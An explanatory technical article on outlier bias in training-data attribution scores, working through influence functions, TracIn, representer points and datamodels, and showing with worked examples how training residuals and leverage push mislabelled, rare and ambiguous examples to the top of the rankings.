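# Outlier Bias in Training-Data Attribution

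## What example-importance scores measure

Training-data attribution methods assign each training example a score for its effect on a trained model or on one of the model's predictions. Researchers use the scores to explain individual predictions, find errors in datasets and decide which data to keep. The methods often give the highest scores to examples that are mislabelled, have a high loss, are misclassified by the model or lie close to the boundary between two classes. This tendency is called outlier bias. The same few examples also tend to score highly for many unrelated predictions.

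*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) illustrates the pattern with a small neural network that reads a surname letter by letter and predicts its language of origin. The network was trained on 20,000 surnames from 18 languages, and it correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The researchers then used an influence function, the best-known attribution score, to find the training names that most supported that answer. The top six were Tokovoi, Nasikan, Bakai, Mihailutsa, Jugai and Mikhailutsa. All six are labelled Russian in the dataset, but the network classified them all as Japanese. Most look nothing like Vasyukov. The training data contained similar names, such as Gasyukov and Tsayukov, but these reached the top only when the researchers normalised the score by dividing it by a measure of each name's overall effect on the model.

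Whether the first list is a failure depends on its purpose. It may well correctly identify the names whose removal from the training data would most weaken the network's classification of Vasyukov as Russian, but it is baffling as an explanation of that classification.

### Loss, gradient, Hessian and margin

A classifier turns an input into one raw score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. For a name labelled Russian, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gives Russian a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 if it gives 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gives 0.01. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute the logits, to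 lower the average loss over the training examples.

The gradient of the loss on one example is a list with one entry per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, so an example's gradient shows which direction the example pushes the model and how strongly. When the gradients of two examples point in similar directions, a small step against one gradient lowers the loss on both examples.

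The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change, and so how sharply the loss curves around the trained values. Small changes along a steep direction raise the loss quickly because many training examples depend on the parameters' current values, while even large changes along a flat direction barely raise it.

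The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the model's two highest-scoring classes tie. An example's margin is its signed distance from that boundary, negative when the model misclassifies the example. This distance is hard to compute for a deep network, so *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead measures the margin as the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. With only two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is this margin. The loss is near zero when m is large and positive, and roughly |m| when m is large and negative. All six surnames in the first list have negative margins.

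### The leave-one-out effect and its estimates

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it and retrain the model. The resulting change in the model or a prediction is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every example takes one training run per example, or 50,000 runs for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. Two training runs on the same data also differ by chance, and that difference can hide the effect of a single example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists this variability among the field's unsolved problems.

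An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without any retraining. One imagines giving training example i slightly more weight in the average loss and works out how fast the loss on a test example t would fall. With gᵢ and gₜ for the gradients of the two examples and H for the Hessian, the answer is

influence(i, t) = gₜ · H⁻¹gᵢ

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient gᵢ measures how strongly example i pushes on each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss curves little and small where it curves sharply. The product with gₜ then picks out the part of that change that affects the test loss. Under this sign convention, which Barshan and colleagues use, a positive score means the example is helpful, and removing it raises the test loss by about the score divided by the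 number of training examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) puts a minus sign in front, so a positive score there means the example is harmful.

A small example shows how accurate the estimate is. A model with one parameter is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising half the squared error, so the fitted value is their mean, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the influence function predicts that removing the 10 will shift the parameter by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The mean of the other three numbers is 2, so the true shift is −2. The estimated shift is in the right direction but a quarter too small, and this relative error shrinks as the dataset grows.

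The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, can meet this condition. Koh and Liang took the 500 handwritten digits with the largest influence on one test image, removed each in turn, retrained, and found that the predicted and actual changes matched closely. Deep networks do not meet this condition, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews work that found discrepancies between the estimates and real retraining. The usual fix replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix and adds a small constant along the diagonal so that the inverse exists. Barez and colleagues explain that the new formula is exact for a slightly different question, namely how the model would respond to extra weight on example i if its parameters and its predictions on the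 training set had to stay close to what they are now.

TracIn follows the training run instead. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an ideal version: whenever a training step uses example i, record how much the loss on t falls, and add up the falls. If every step uses one example, the credits of all the training examples sum to the total fall in the test loss over the whole run. The practical version works from checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

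TracIn(i, t) = Σₖ ηₖ gᵢ(k) · gₜ(k)

Here k indexes the checkpoints, ηₖ is the training step size at checkpoint k, and both gradients are computed at that checkpoint. A positive product means that a step on example i would have lowered the loss on t at that checkpoint. Setting t equal to i gives self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss. TracIn needs no Hessian, and Pruthi and colleagues see a second advantage over leave-one-out when a dataset contains near copies. Deleting one of two identical photographs changes almost nothing because the other remains in the dataset, whereas TracIn assigns influence to both. However, the formula assumes plain gradient descent. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) attributes part of the error in such scores to a mismatch between the formula and the optimiser, batches or learning-rate schedule used in training.

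Representer points split a prediction into a sum of contributions. The last layer of a network computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, numbers that the earlier layers extract from the input. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that if training penalises the squared size of the last layer's weights, and has come to rest where the gradient is zero, then the logits for t are exactly the sum over all n training examples of

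representer value(i, t) = αᵢ (fᵢ · fₜ), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂Lᵢ/∂Φᵢ

The features of the two examples are fᵢ and fₜ, λ is the strength of the penalty, and the derivative measures how strongly the loss Lᵢ responds to the training example's own logits Φᵢ. The score is the similarity between the two examples' features multiplied by a weight that depends only on the training example. Training examples with positive scores are called excitatory because they raise a class's logit, and those with negative scores, which lower it, are called inhibitory. In one case that Yeh and colleagues describe, a network mistook an antelope for a deer, and the most inhibitory examples included photographs that showed an antelope beside another animal and carried the other animal's label. Because the score measures the effect on logits rather than loss, an example that pushes the model towards a wrong answer counts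 as excitatory even though it increases the loss. Few networks already satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the method refits the last layer to imitate the original outputs. On a CIFAR-10 network, this took less than a minute and reproduced the outputs with a correlation of almost 1.

Datamodels go back to retraining, in bulk. Ilyas and colleagues train a large number of models, each on a random subset S of the training data, and record the margin of each model on the test example t. A linear regression then predicts the margin from the list of examples that were in the subset:

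margin(t; S) ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

The score for example i is its weight wᵢ, which estimates how much the margin changes, on average over random subsets, when the example is present. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on half-sized subsets, at 17 seconds each, or about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors. The regression's predictions for new subsets correlated with the real outcomes at above 0.99. The researchers also used the scores to find small sets of training images that a prediction depends on. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images out of 50,000 was enough to make the model misclassify the image. Datamodels describe a training recipe, averaged over its random choices, while the other three scores describe one particular trained network.

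These scores often produce different rankings, and approximation error doesn't fully explain the differences. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a logistic regression for small pictures of clothing, a model simple enough that each quantity can be computed accurately. Ranking training examples by their effect on the test loss gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on a logit. The effect of a single gradient step was almost uncorrelated with the inverse-Hessian response, which accounts for the model settling into a new minimum. Two scores can therefore disagree while both are correct, because they measure different quantities.

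### From finding outliers to explaining predictions

Statisticians built the first of these measures to find outliers. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to robust statistics, especially work on linear regression, where a single bad observation can distort the fit by any amount. In the paper's illustration, adding one stray point to data on the line y = 2x turns the least-squares fit nearly at a right angle to that line. Early methods looked for the most likely outlier, and several picked the observation with the largest residual, the gap between the target and the model's output. Frank Hampel published the influence function in 1974. R. Dennis Cook's distance, published in 1977, measures how far all the fitted values move when an observation is deleted, so each observation gets one score that isn't tied to any particular prediction.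 In 2017, Koh and Liang applied the mathematics to a new question, "Why did the system make this prediction?", and scored training examples separately for each test input. The six misclassified surnames would probably have satisfied Hampel and Cook, but they don't satisfy someone asking that question about Vasyukov.

### Four kinds of outlier

The word "outlier" runs together at least four kinds of example, and not all of them have high loss.

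A mislabelled example has an ordinary input and a wrong label, such as a photograph of a car labelled "truck". While the model's prediction still follows what it learned from similar photographs, the wrong label gets a low probability and the loss is high. The loss can fall later if the network memorises the label. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) points out that large networks can reach zero training error even on randomly assigned labels. When Pruthi and colleagues corrupted a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels, their network still ended up matching 99.6% of the training labels, so it must have learned nearly all of the wrong ones. A score computed only from the final parameters can then be quite different from the TracIn score for the same mislabelled example, because TracIn also uses checkpoints from before the network memorised the label.

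An ambiguous example has an input that fits two labels, like a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. It lies near the decision boundary, so its margin is close to zero. Unless the network memorises it, its loss is moderate, about 0.7 when the probability is split evenly between two classes. Ambiguous and mislabelled examples are easily confused in practice. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, for example, includes both among the suspicious images it displays.

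Rare but correctly labelled inputs, such as a car photographed from an unusual angle, often have high loss because the training data contains few similar examples, at least until the network learns them one by one. In the experiments of *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023), making examples harder and making labels noisier both raised the loss and lowered the model's confidence, so a filter that discards high-loss data would remove valuable examples along with the errors. Tracking how the model's fit to each example changes during training can help to distinguish the two. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) considers a model that first fits one half of the data perfectly and then trains only on the other half. The paper proves that a simplified linear model forgets mislabelled examples from the first half much faster than rare ones.

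An input far from all the others, such as a picture of a dog in a set of handwritten digits, can have a high or low loss. If it falls deep on the side of the decision boundary that matches its label, its margin is large and its loss is close to zero. It may still affect the model strongly through its leverage, the pull it has on the fit because it lies far from the other inputs.

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) formally defines three of the four kinds, all but ambiguous inputs. A wrong label changes the probability of the label given the input but not the distribution of inputs. A rare input has a small but positive probability under the distribution that produced the data, while an input from outside it has zero probability. An input from outside the distribution may be an error to delete, whereas a rare one may be a reason to collect more like it. The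 six surnames belong with the rare or the ambiguous examples. Their labels are right, but a short name like Jugai or Bakai provides little information to a network whose only input is letters.

A ranking by influence can include several kinds of training example. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) tests models trained with deliberately flipped labels and lists the ten most harmful training examples for a misclassified test image. All ten had flipped labels when the test image was a handwritten digit, but only three did when it was a chest X-ray, and those ten included scans with odd patterns or artefacts.

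## How the training residual sets the size of the score

Influence functions, TracIn and representer points all score a training example with a product. One part of the product measures how similarly the model treats the training example and the test example. The other part measures how badly the model fits the training example and doesn't depend on the test example. In a classifier, this second part is the residual, which is one minus the probability the model assigns to the labelled class. A large residual can rank a training example at the top even when it has little in common with the test example, and this is the main cause of outlier bias.

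### The residual inside the gradient

A parameter affects the loss only through the model's output. The chain rule of calculus therefore splits an example's gradient into two factors:

gradient = (derivative of the loss with respect to the output) × (derivative of the output with respect to the parameters)

The derivative of the output depends on the input and the model. The label enters through the derivative of the loss.

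Logistic regression shows what the derivative of the loss amounts to. Write the label y as +1 or −1, the input's features as x and the parameters as θ. The logit is θ · x, the margin is m = y(θ · x), and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is

−1/(1 + eᵐ) = −(1 − p) = −r

where p is the probability of the labelled class and r is the residual. The derivative of the margin with respect to the parameters is yx, so the whole gradient is −r y x. The input and the label fix the line along which it points. Its length is the residual times the length of the feature vector.

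Putting this gradient into the influence function for a training example i and a test example t gives

influence(i, t) = yᵢyₜ · rᵢ · rₜ · (xₜ · H⁻¹xᵢ)

This is Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, apart from their minus sign. The product yᵢyₜ is positive when the labels agree, and the bracket compares the two inputs after adjusting for curvature. The test residual rₜ is the same for every training example, so it scales every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The training residual rᵢ grows with the training loss, so it affects the ranking, and Koh and Liang observe that it allows outliers to dominate the model's parameters.

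They also tested the formula without the residual rᵢ, on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images whose influence was close to zero then received high scores. The residual therefore belongs in the estimate. Removing a single example that the model already fits well usually changes little, so a score meant to estimate the leave-one-out effect should be small for that example.

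For the same model, TracIn adds up one term per checkpoint:

TracIn(i, t) = Σₖ ηₖ yᵢyₜ rᵢ(k) rₜ(k) (xᵢ · xₜ)

This score no longer includes the Hessian, but it still includes both residuals, now measured at each checkpoint k. In a representer value, the residual is part of the coefficient αᵢ, which equals rᵢ/(2λn) for the logit of the labelled class.

When Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to imitate an existing network, the coefficient instead measures the gap between the refitted and original outputs. A mislabelled example that the original network misclassified therefore does not necessarily have a large coefficient.

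In a deep network, the derivative of the output with respect to all the parameters takes the place of x. In *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) write all three scores for a single-output model as a derivative of the loss multiplied by a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Representer points compare last-layer features, TracIn compares output gradients at each checkpoint, and influence functions compare output gradients adjusted by the inverse Hessian. Tsai and colleagues call the derivative of the loss the "global importance" of a training example because it is the same for every test example. TracIn fits this form a little loosely because its derivative and kernel change at every checkpoint.

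Datamodels use no gradients, so their formula contains no explicit residual. But they still measure the effect of including or excluding an example, and that effect may be small if the model would fit the example without training on it.

### Four training points

Suppose a logistic regression has four training points with feature vectors of equal length. The model gives their labelled classes probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05.

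| Probability of labelled class | Margin | Loss | Residual | Gradient length, relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.05 | −2.9 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 95 |

The point on the decision boundary has 50 times the weight of the most confidently fitted point, and the misclassified point has 95 times the weight. The confidently fitted point can rank above either one only if its greater similarity to the test example makes up for the difference in weight.

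Feature similarity often can't make up for a small training residual. Suppose we ignore curvature and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the confidently fitted point matches the test example exactly, its cosine is 1. The misclassified point reaches the same score with a cosine of only 0.0105, an angle of 89.4 degrees. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a misclassified point with random features would usually have a score larger in magnitude, whether positive or negative, than the exact match.

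The table also shows that the residual and the loss are nearly equal for well-fitted points but diverge for badly fitted ones. The loss can grow without limit, while a classifier's residual never exceeds 1. If the probability falls from 0.05 to 0.0001, the loss triples to 9.2, but the residual rises by only about 5%. The residual therefore separates well-fitted examples from badly fitted ones but hardly distinguishes between the badly fitted ones. Their ranking by score depends mostly on the inputs and the curvature. In regression with squared error, the residual has no upper limit, so one wildly wrong target can outweigh everything else.

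### The low-loss penalty

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call this effect the low-loss penalty: gradient-based scores mark down any training example that the model predicts confidently. Their Theorem 4.1 states when a lower loss guarantees a smaller derivative. It concerns a model with a single output a and requires a non-negative loss ℓ(a) that

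- is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that its slope always increases with a; and
- either decreases steadily as a rises or is even, meaning that ℓ(a) = ℓ(−a).

Under these conditions, if ℓ(a) is less than ℓ(b), the slope of ℓ is smaller in absolute value at a than at b.

If a strictly convex loss is either decreasing or even, a lower loss means a slope closer to zero. For a decreasing loss, a lower loss means a larger output, where strict convexity makes the slope greater. The slope of a decreasing function is never positive, so a greater slope is closer to zero. An even loss is decreasing on the negative side, so the same argument applies there, and by symmetry the result also holds on the positive side. Logistic loss is a decreasing function of the margin and squared error is an even function of the residual, so the result applies to both.

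The theorem orders only the output derivatives, not the other factor in the gradient. An example with a low loss can still have a large gradient if its output is very sensitive to the parameters.

With more than two classes, Hammoudeh and Lowd say that the ordering generally holds but has exceptions. The derivative of the loss now has an entry for every class, equal to the probability minus one for the labelled class and the probability itself for each of the others. Suppose there are ten classes, and one example has a probability of 0.5 on its labelled class and 0.5 on a single wrong class. Its loss is 0.69 and its output gradient has length 0.71. Another example has 0.45 on its labelled class and spreads the remaining 0.55 evenly over the nine wrong classes. Its loss is higher, at 0.80, but its output gradient is shorter, at 0.58. Such reversals are limited because the length always lies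 between the residual r and √2 times r. An example with more than √2 times the residual of another therefore always has the longer output gradient.

A low loss doesn't show that an example was unimportant in training. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that similar examples in a group can lower one another's losses. Imagine 99 identical examples with target 1 and a model that predicts a single number f for all of them. Training minimises half the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of f²/2, which pulls the prediction towards zero. The best prediction is 99/100 = 0.99, so each example has a residual of 0.01. Removing one example lowers the prediction by about 0.0001. Removing all 99 lowers it by 0.99, roughly a hundred times the sum of the separate effects. In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd describe experiments on real models in which adding up influence scores also tended to underestimate the effect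 of removing a whole group, although the sums ranked the groups fairly well.

### Influence as the response to a target, times the residual

The examples in such a group have small scores, but the prediction still depends on their labels. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, separate these two facts exactly. They define the target response as the rate at which a prediction changes when the target of one training example changes and the model settles into its new minimum. The target-response Jacobian is the table of these rates for every pair of prediction and training example. If influence means the effect of extra weight on the prediction itself, rather than on the test loss, then

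influence(i, t) = target response(i, t) × rᵢ

The residual here keeps its sign: it is the target minus the model's output.

In the earlier example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4. Raising any one of them by 1 raises the mean by 0.25, so all four have the same target response. Their residuals are −3, −2, −1 and 6, so their influences are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5. The 10 ranks highest only because it is farthest from the mean. A perfectly fitted point has zero influence, however much the fit depends on its target. For example, if the data included a fifth number, 4, its residual would be zero and removing it would leave the mean unchanged, but recording it as a 9 would raise the mean to 5.

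The general proof compares two small changes to a trained model. At the minimum, the gradients of the training examples and any penalty sum to zero. For squared error or logistic loss, the gradient of example i is −rᵢψ, where ψ is the derivative of the model's output for that example with respect to the parameters.

1. Raise the target of example i by a small amount δ. The residual rises by δ, so the gradient of example i changes by −δψ. To restore the balance, the parameters move by δH⁻¹ψ/n, where n is the number of training examples.
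2. Raise the weight of example i by δ instead. The gradient gains an extra −δrᵢψ, and the parameters move by δrᵢH⁻¹ψ/n.

The two movements differ only by the factor rᵢ. For small changes, giving an example more weight is therefore equivalent to moving its target further from the model's output. Deleting the example corresponds to moving its target onto the output. For a finite deletion in linear regression, classical statistics divides the estimated change by one minus the point's leverage, which is how much its prediction moves per unit change in its own target. For the 10, this gives 1.5/(1 − 0.25) = 2, which is exactly how far the mean falls when the 10 is removed.

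The identity requires the total gradient to be zero and the Hessian to be invertible. It holds in this form for squared error, logistic loss and the Poisson loss used for counts. With several classes, influence is the sum of each class's residual times its target response. Other losses may need a different multiplier. For absolute error no multiplier exists, because a small change in a target generally doesn't change the fit, while a change in weight can. The algebra still works if the same substitute, such as the Gauss–Newton matrix, replaces the Hessian on both sides.

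Weighting by the residual gives a reason to doubt an axiom that Tsai and colleagues propose for all training-data explanations. The axiom requires that a training example with no effect on its own prediction have no effect on any other prediction. They reason that the label of such an example evidently doesn't matter to the model. But when the residual is the weight, any example the model fits perfectly has a score of zero for its own prediction, and the model may fit it perfectly because of its label.

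### Testing the identity by refitting

Geertsema and Geertsema tested whether influence can substitute for the target response. They trained networks with one hidden layer, changed the target of a randomly chosen training example, refitted the network from its existing parameters, and recorded how far each prediction moved. They compared these movements with those predicted using the target response and using influence. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average movement, and negative for anything worse than that guess. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds, using 100 target changes per seed for the tabular datasets and 20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

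| Dataset | Training examples | R², target response | R², influence | Correlation of influence with actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #1 (synthetic regression) | 2,000 | 0.998 | −0.416 | 0.02 |
| MAGIC (telescope data) | 14,265 | 1.000 | −0.203 | −0.08 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 1,000,000 | 0.991 | −0.208 | 0.03 |
| MNIST (digits) | 2,000 | 0.924 | −0.203 | −0.37 |

Influence fails here for three separate reasons, and all of them follow from the identity.

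Small residuals make the predicted changes too small. On MNIST, the model gave the median training image a probability of about 0.92 on its labelled class, and the changes predicted by influence varied only a tenth as much as the real ones. In kernel ridge regression, whose predictions are exactly linear in the targets, weakening the penalty moved the fit closer to the training targets and shrank the influence scores towards zero. The target response still predicted every change perfectly.

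When a model overshoots about as often as it undershoots, multiplying by the residual reverses the direction of roughly half of the predicted changes. If the target changes are equally likely to be upward or downward, the correlation between the predictions before and after this multiplication is μ/√(μ² + σ²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals, weighted towards the examples to which the prediction responds most. With a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is about 0.1.

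With several classes, the effect of changing a label also depends on the new label. Changing a 4 into a 9 affects a model differently from changing it into a 1, but influence gives the training image the same score in both cases. This is why the correlation on MNIST is weak. Its negative sign depends only on a convention for comparing label changes with weight changes.

Another experiment used a dataset of house prices in 20,640 Californian districts, 965 of which have the same recorded value because the records cap prices at about $500,000. It tested how well the target response and influence predict the change in the model's predictions if those values had been between 5% and 50% higher. Across the districts held out of training, the target response predicted the result of refitting with an R² of at least 0.977, while influence reached at most 0.274.

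These results somewhat favor the target response, because the experiments changed targets, while influence measures the response to a change in an example's weight. Geertsema and Geertsema say that influence measures this correctly. The comparison matters when somebody uses influence to choose which targets to change, and they cite researchers who ranked training examples by influence on a fairness measure and then flipped the labels of the highest-ranked examples. The networks were also small and trained to very precise convergence, and the classification experiments moved at most 0.3 of a label's probability at a time. When the Gauss–Newton matrix replaced the exact Hessian, the target response's R² on MNIST fell from 0.92 to 0.74.

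To remove the residual from a score, a program only has to use the gradient of the model's output instead of the gradient of the training loss. The result is the target response, up to a constant factor. In a two-class model, the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), also has no residual, because the log-odds is the margin. Whether to remove the residual depends on whether the question is about the example's presence in the training set or its label.

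### Why the final checkpoint makes matters worse

Training shrinks residuals, so an example's score depends on which checkpoints the method uses. Influence functions and representer points use only the final parameters. By the end of training, the model may closely fit most of the training data, including the examples from which it learned the pattern behind a prediction. TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, when those examples still had large residuals.

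Three hypothetical training examples, followed over four checkpoints, show the difference. All three are equally similar to the test example, and the step size and test residual stay constant.

| Training example | Probability of labelled class at each checkpoint | Final residual | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned early | 0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.611 |
| Wrong label, memorised late | 0.02, 0.1, 0.6, 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.29 |
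| Still misclassified | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The misclassified example weighs 900 times as much as the one learned early at the final checkpoint, but less than five times as much over the whole of training. The memorised example has almost no weight in the final ranking, although its wrong label strongly influenced the model for most of the run.

Pruthi and colleagues found signs of this difference when they examined which checkpoints TracIn needs. Checkpoints saved after training has converged add little because their gradients are tiny, and they warn that a score computed from the final model alone could be noisy. On a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, they compared scores from selected checkpoints with scores computed over every training step. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full scores than the last checkpoint did. Checkpoints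 from periods when the loss was falling fast were more informative than the same number of evenly spaced checkpoints.

Tsai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the kernel fixed at the final parameters and changing only the weight on each training example. One version used the derivative of the loss from the final model as the weight, and the other used the sum of the derivatives from every training step that had used the example. The researchers then removed the training examples with the most negative scores, up to a tenth of the data, and measured how much the model's output for the test example rose. A larger rise means that the removed examples had held the output down more. On MNIST, the average rise was 2.41 with the final derivative and 3.52 with the sum. On CIFAR-10, it was 2.81 and 3.26. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for either dataset. Summing also helped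 with the influence-function kernel, increasing the rise from 2.56 to 3.66 on MNIST and from 3.02 to 3.46 on CIFAR-10.

These were small networks that separated two classes at a time, and not every score that uses earlier checkpoints had the advantage. TracIn did best on MNIST, at 4.20, but its 2.84 on CIFAR-10 was no better than the final derivative with a fixed kernel. TracIn recomputes both the similarities and the residuals at each checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

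Summing over training weakens the low-loss penalty but does not remove it. An example that the model learns within a few steps has a large residual only briefly, and widely spaced checkpoints can miss it. When Hammoudeh and Lowd planted handwritten zeros among photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, TracIn was up to ten times better than the final-model scores at finding the planted images, but still performed poorly. The version of TracIn that counts only the steps in which an example was used can also give two identical images very different scores if one is used just before a sharp fall in the loss and the other just after it.

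The test example's residual also matters when a score sums over several checkpoints, because it determines how much each checkpoint counts. At a single checkpoint, it multiplies every training example's score equally. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the test gradient tends to be largest early in training, while the parameters are still close to random, and when the model's current prediction conflicts with its final one. A TracIn score for a confident prediction therefore gives the most weight to checkpoints from before the model reached that prediction, and the least to those where it was already confident.

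## How unusual inputs and curvature change the score

Apart from the residual, a training example's score depends on its input. An unusual input gives the example more influence per unit of residual, because few other examples constrain the model's predictions there. For the same reason, the model can fit the example's label more closely, which shrinks the residual. An outlier can therefore rank at the top or too low to be noticed, depending on which effect is stronger.

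### Leverage in linear regression

A linear regression predicts a target from a weighted sum of input features. Its fitted values are themselves weighted sums of the training targets, and statisticians call the table of those weights the hat matrix. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to John Tukey: the matrix turns the targets y into the fitted values, written ŷ. The weights depend on the inputs but not on the targets. An example's leverage, the rise in its fitted value when its target rises by 1, is its own diagonal entry in the table:

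hᵢ = xᵢ · (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input of example i, and X is the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs. When the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian H is XᵀX/n, so leverage equals xᵢ · H⁻¹xᵢ divided by n. The influence function uses the same product, but with a test input in place of one xᵢ.

Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all n examples add up to p, the number of parameters. The average is therefore p/n, and Hoaglin and Welsch suggest examining any point with more than twice the average. At a leverage of 1, the model fits the point exactly, whatever its target is, and in effect uses a whole parameter to do so.

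With a single input feature and an intercept, leverage grows with the squared distance from the average input. With several features, the direction matters too. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) explain that a given distance raises leverage more along a direction in which the inputs vary little. Hoaglin and Welsch predict the strength of ten wood beams from specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 is not extreme on either measure, but it is light and dry while the other light beams are moist, so it has the highest leverage of the ten.

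| Beam | Leverage | Residual | Residual if the fit leaves the beam out | Size of the shift in its fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.44 | −0.76 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.17 | −0.42 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

Beam 6 has the largest residual in the dataset, and beam 4 has the fourth-largest. Removing beam 1 or beam 4 changes each coefficient by roughly 1 to 1.5 standard errors, but removing beam 6 changes them only about a quarter as much.

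Cook's distance combines the two factors in one number. In the form used in course notes from UC San Diego, it is

Dᵢ = (rᵢ² / ps²) × hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)²

where rᵢ is the residual and s² estimates the variance of the noise. A point needs both a sizeable residual and some leverage to have a large Cook's distance. The Carnegie Mellon notes illustrate this with a line of slope 1.96. Adding a point far from the others but close to the line changes the slope only to 2.00. Adding a point with ordinary coordinates that breaks the pattern changes it to 1.69.

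### How an outlier hides its own error

Leverage and residual are not independent, because a high-leverage point pulls the fit towards itself. To see by how much, fit the model without example i and call its prediction for that example q. Now put the example back with q as its target. It adds no error, so the fit stays where it was. Then move the target from q to its real value y. By the definition of leverage, the fitted value follows by h times the change, so it ends at q + h(y − q). The residual that remains is

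y − ŷ = (1 − h)(y − q)

The fitted residual is the leave-one-out residual multiplied by one minus the leverage. With a leverage of 0.9, a leave-one-out residual of 10 corresponds to a fitted residual of 1.

In this example, the model is a line through the origin, fitted to ten points. Nine points have input 1 and target 2. The tenth has input 9, and its target should be 18 but was recorded as 28. Without the tenth point, the slope is 2 and the line misses the recorded target by 10. With it, the slope rises to 3 and the line reaches 27 at input 9, so the tenth point has a residual of 1 and the nine correct points have residuals of −1. All ten points have the same loss, so searching for high-loss examples won't reveal the bad record.

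The tenth point stands out by its leverage, which is 0.9, compared with 0.011 for each of the others. Self-influence is proportional to the squared residual times the leverage, so the tenth point's self-influence is 81 times that of any other point. Its Cook's distance is 81, compared with 0.01 for each of the others.

Self-influence still scores points with very high leverage too low. For a fixed leave-one-out residual, it is proportional to h(1 − h)², which rises with leverage only until h reaches one third and then falls towards zero. A point with a leverage of 0.9 gets about the same self-influence as one with a leverage of 0.009 and the same leave-one-out residual. Cook's distance avoids this because it divides by (1 − h)², which undoes the shrinkage of the residual.

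### Two forms of self-influence in logistic regression

For logistic regression, setting t equal to i in the influence function gives the squared residual times the input's squared length as measured by the inverse Hessian:

self-influence(i) = rᵢ² (xᵢ · H⁻¹xᵢ)

Rodríguez, in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data*, describes how Daryl Pregibon extended leverage to this model in 1981. Each example now enters the Hessian with a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of its labelled class. The same weight appears in its leverage:

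hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(xᵢ · H⁻¹xᵢ)/n

Substituting this into the first formula gives the second form, which Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, use:

self-influence(i)/n = rᵢ²/(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) × hᵢ

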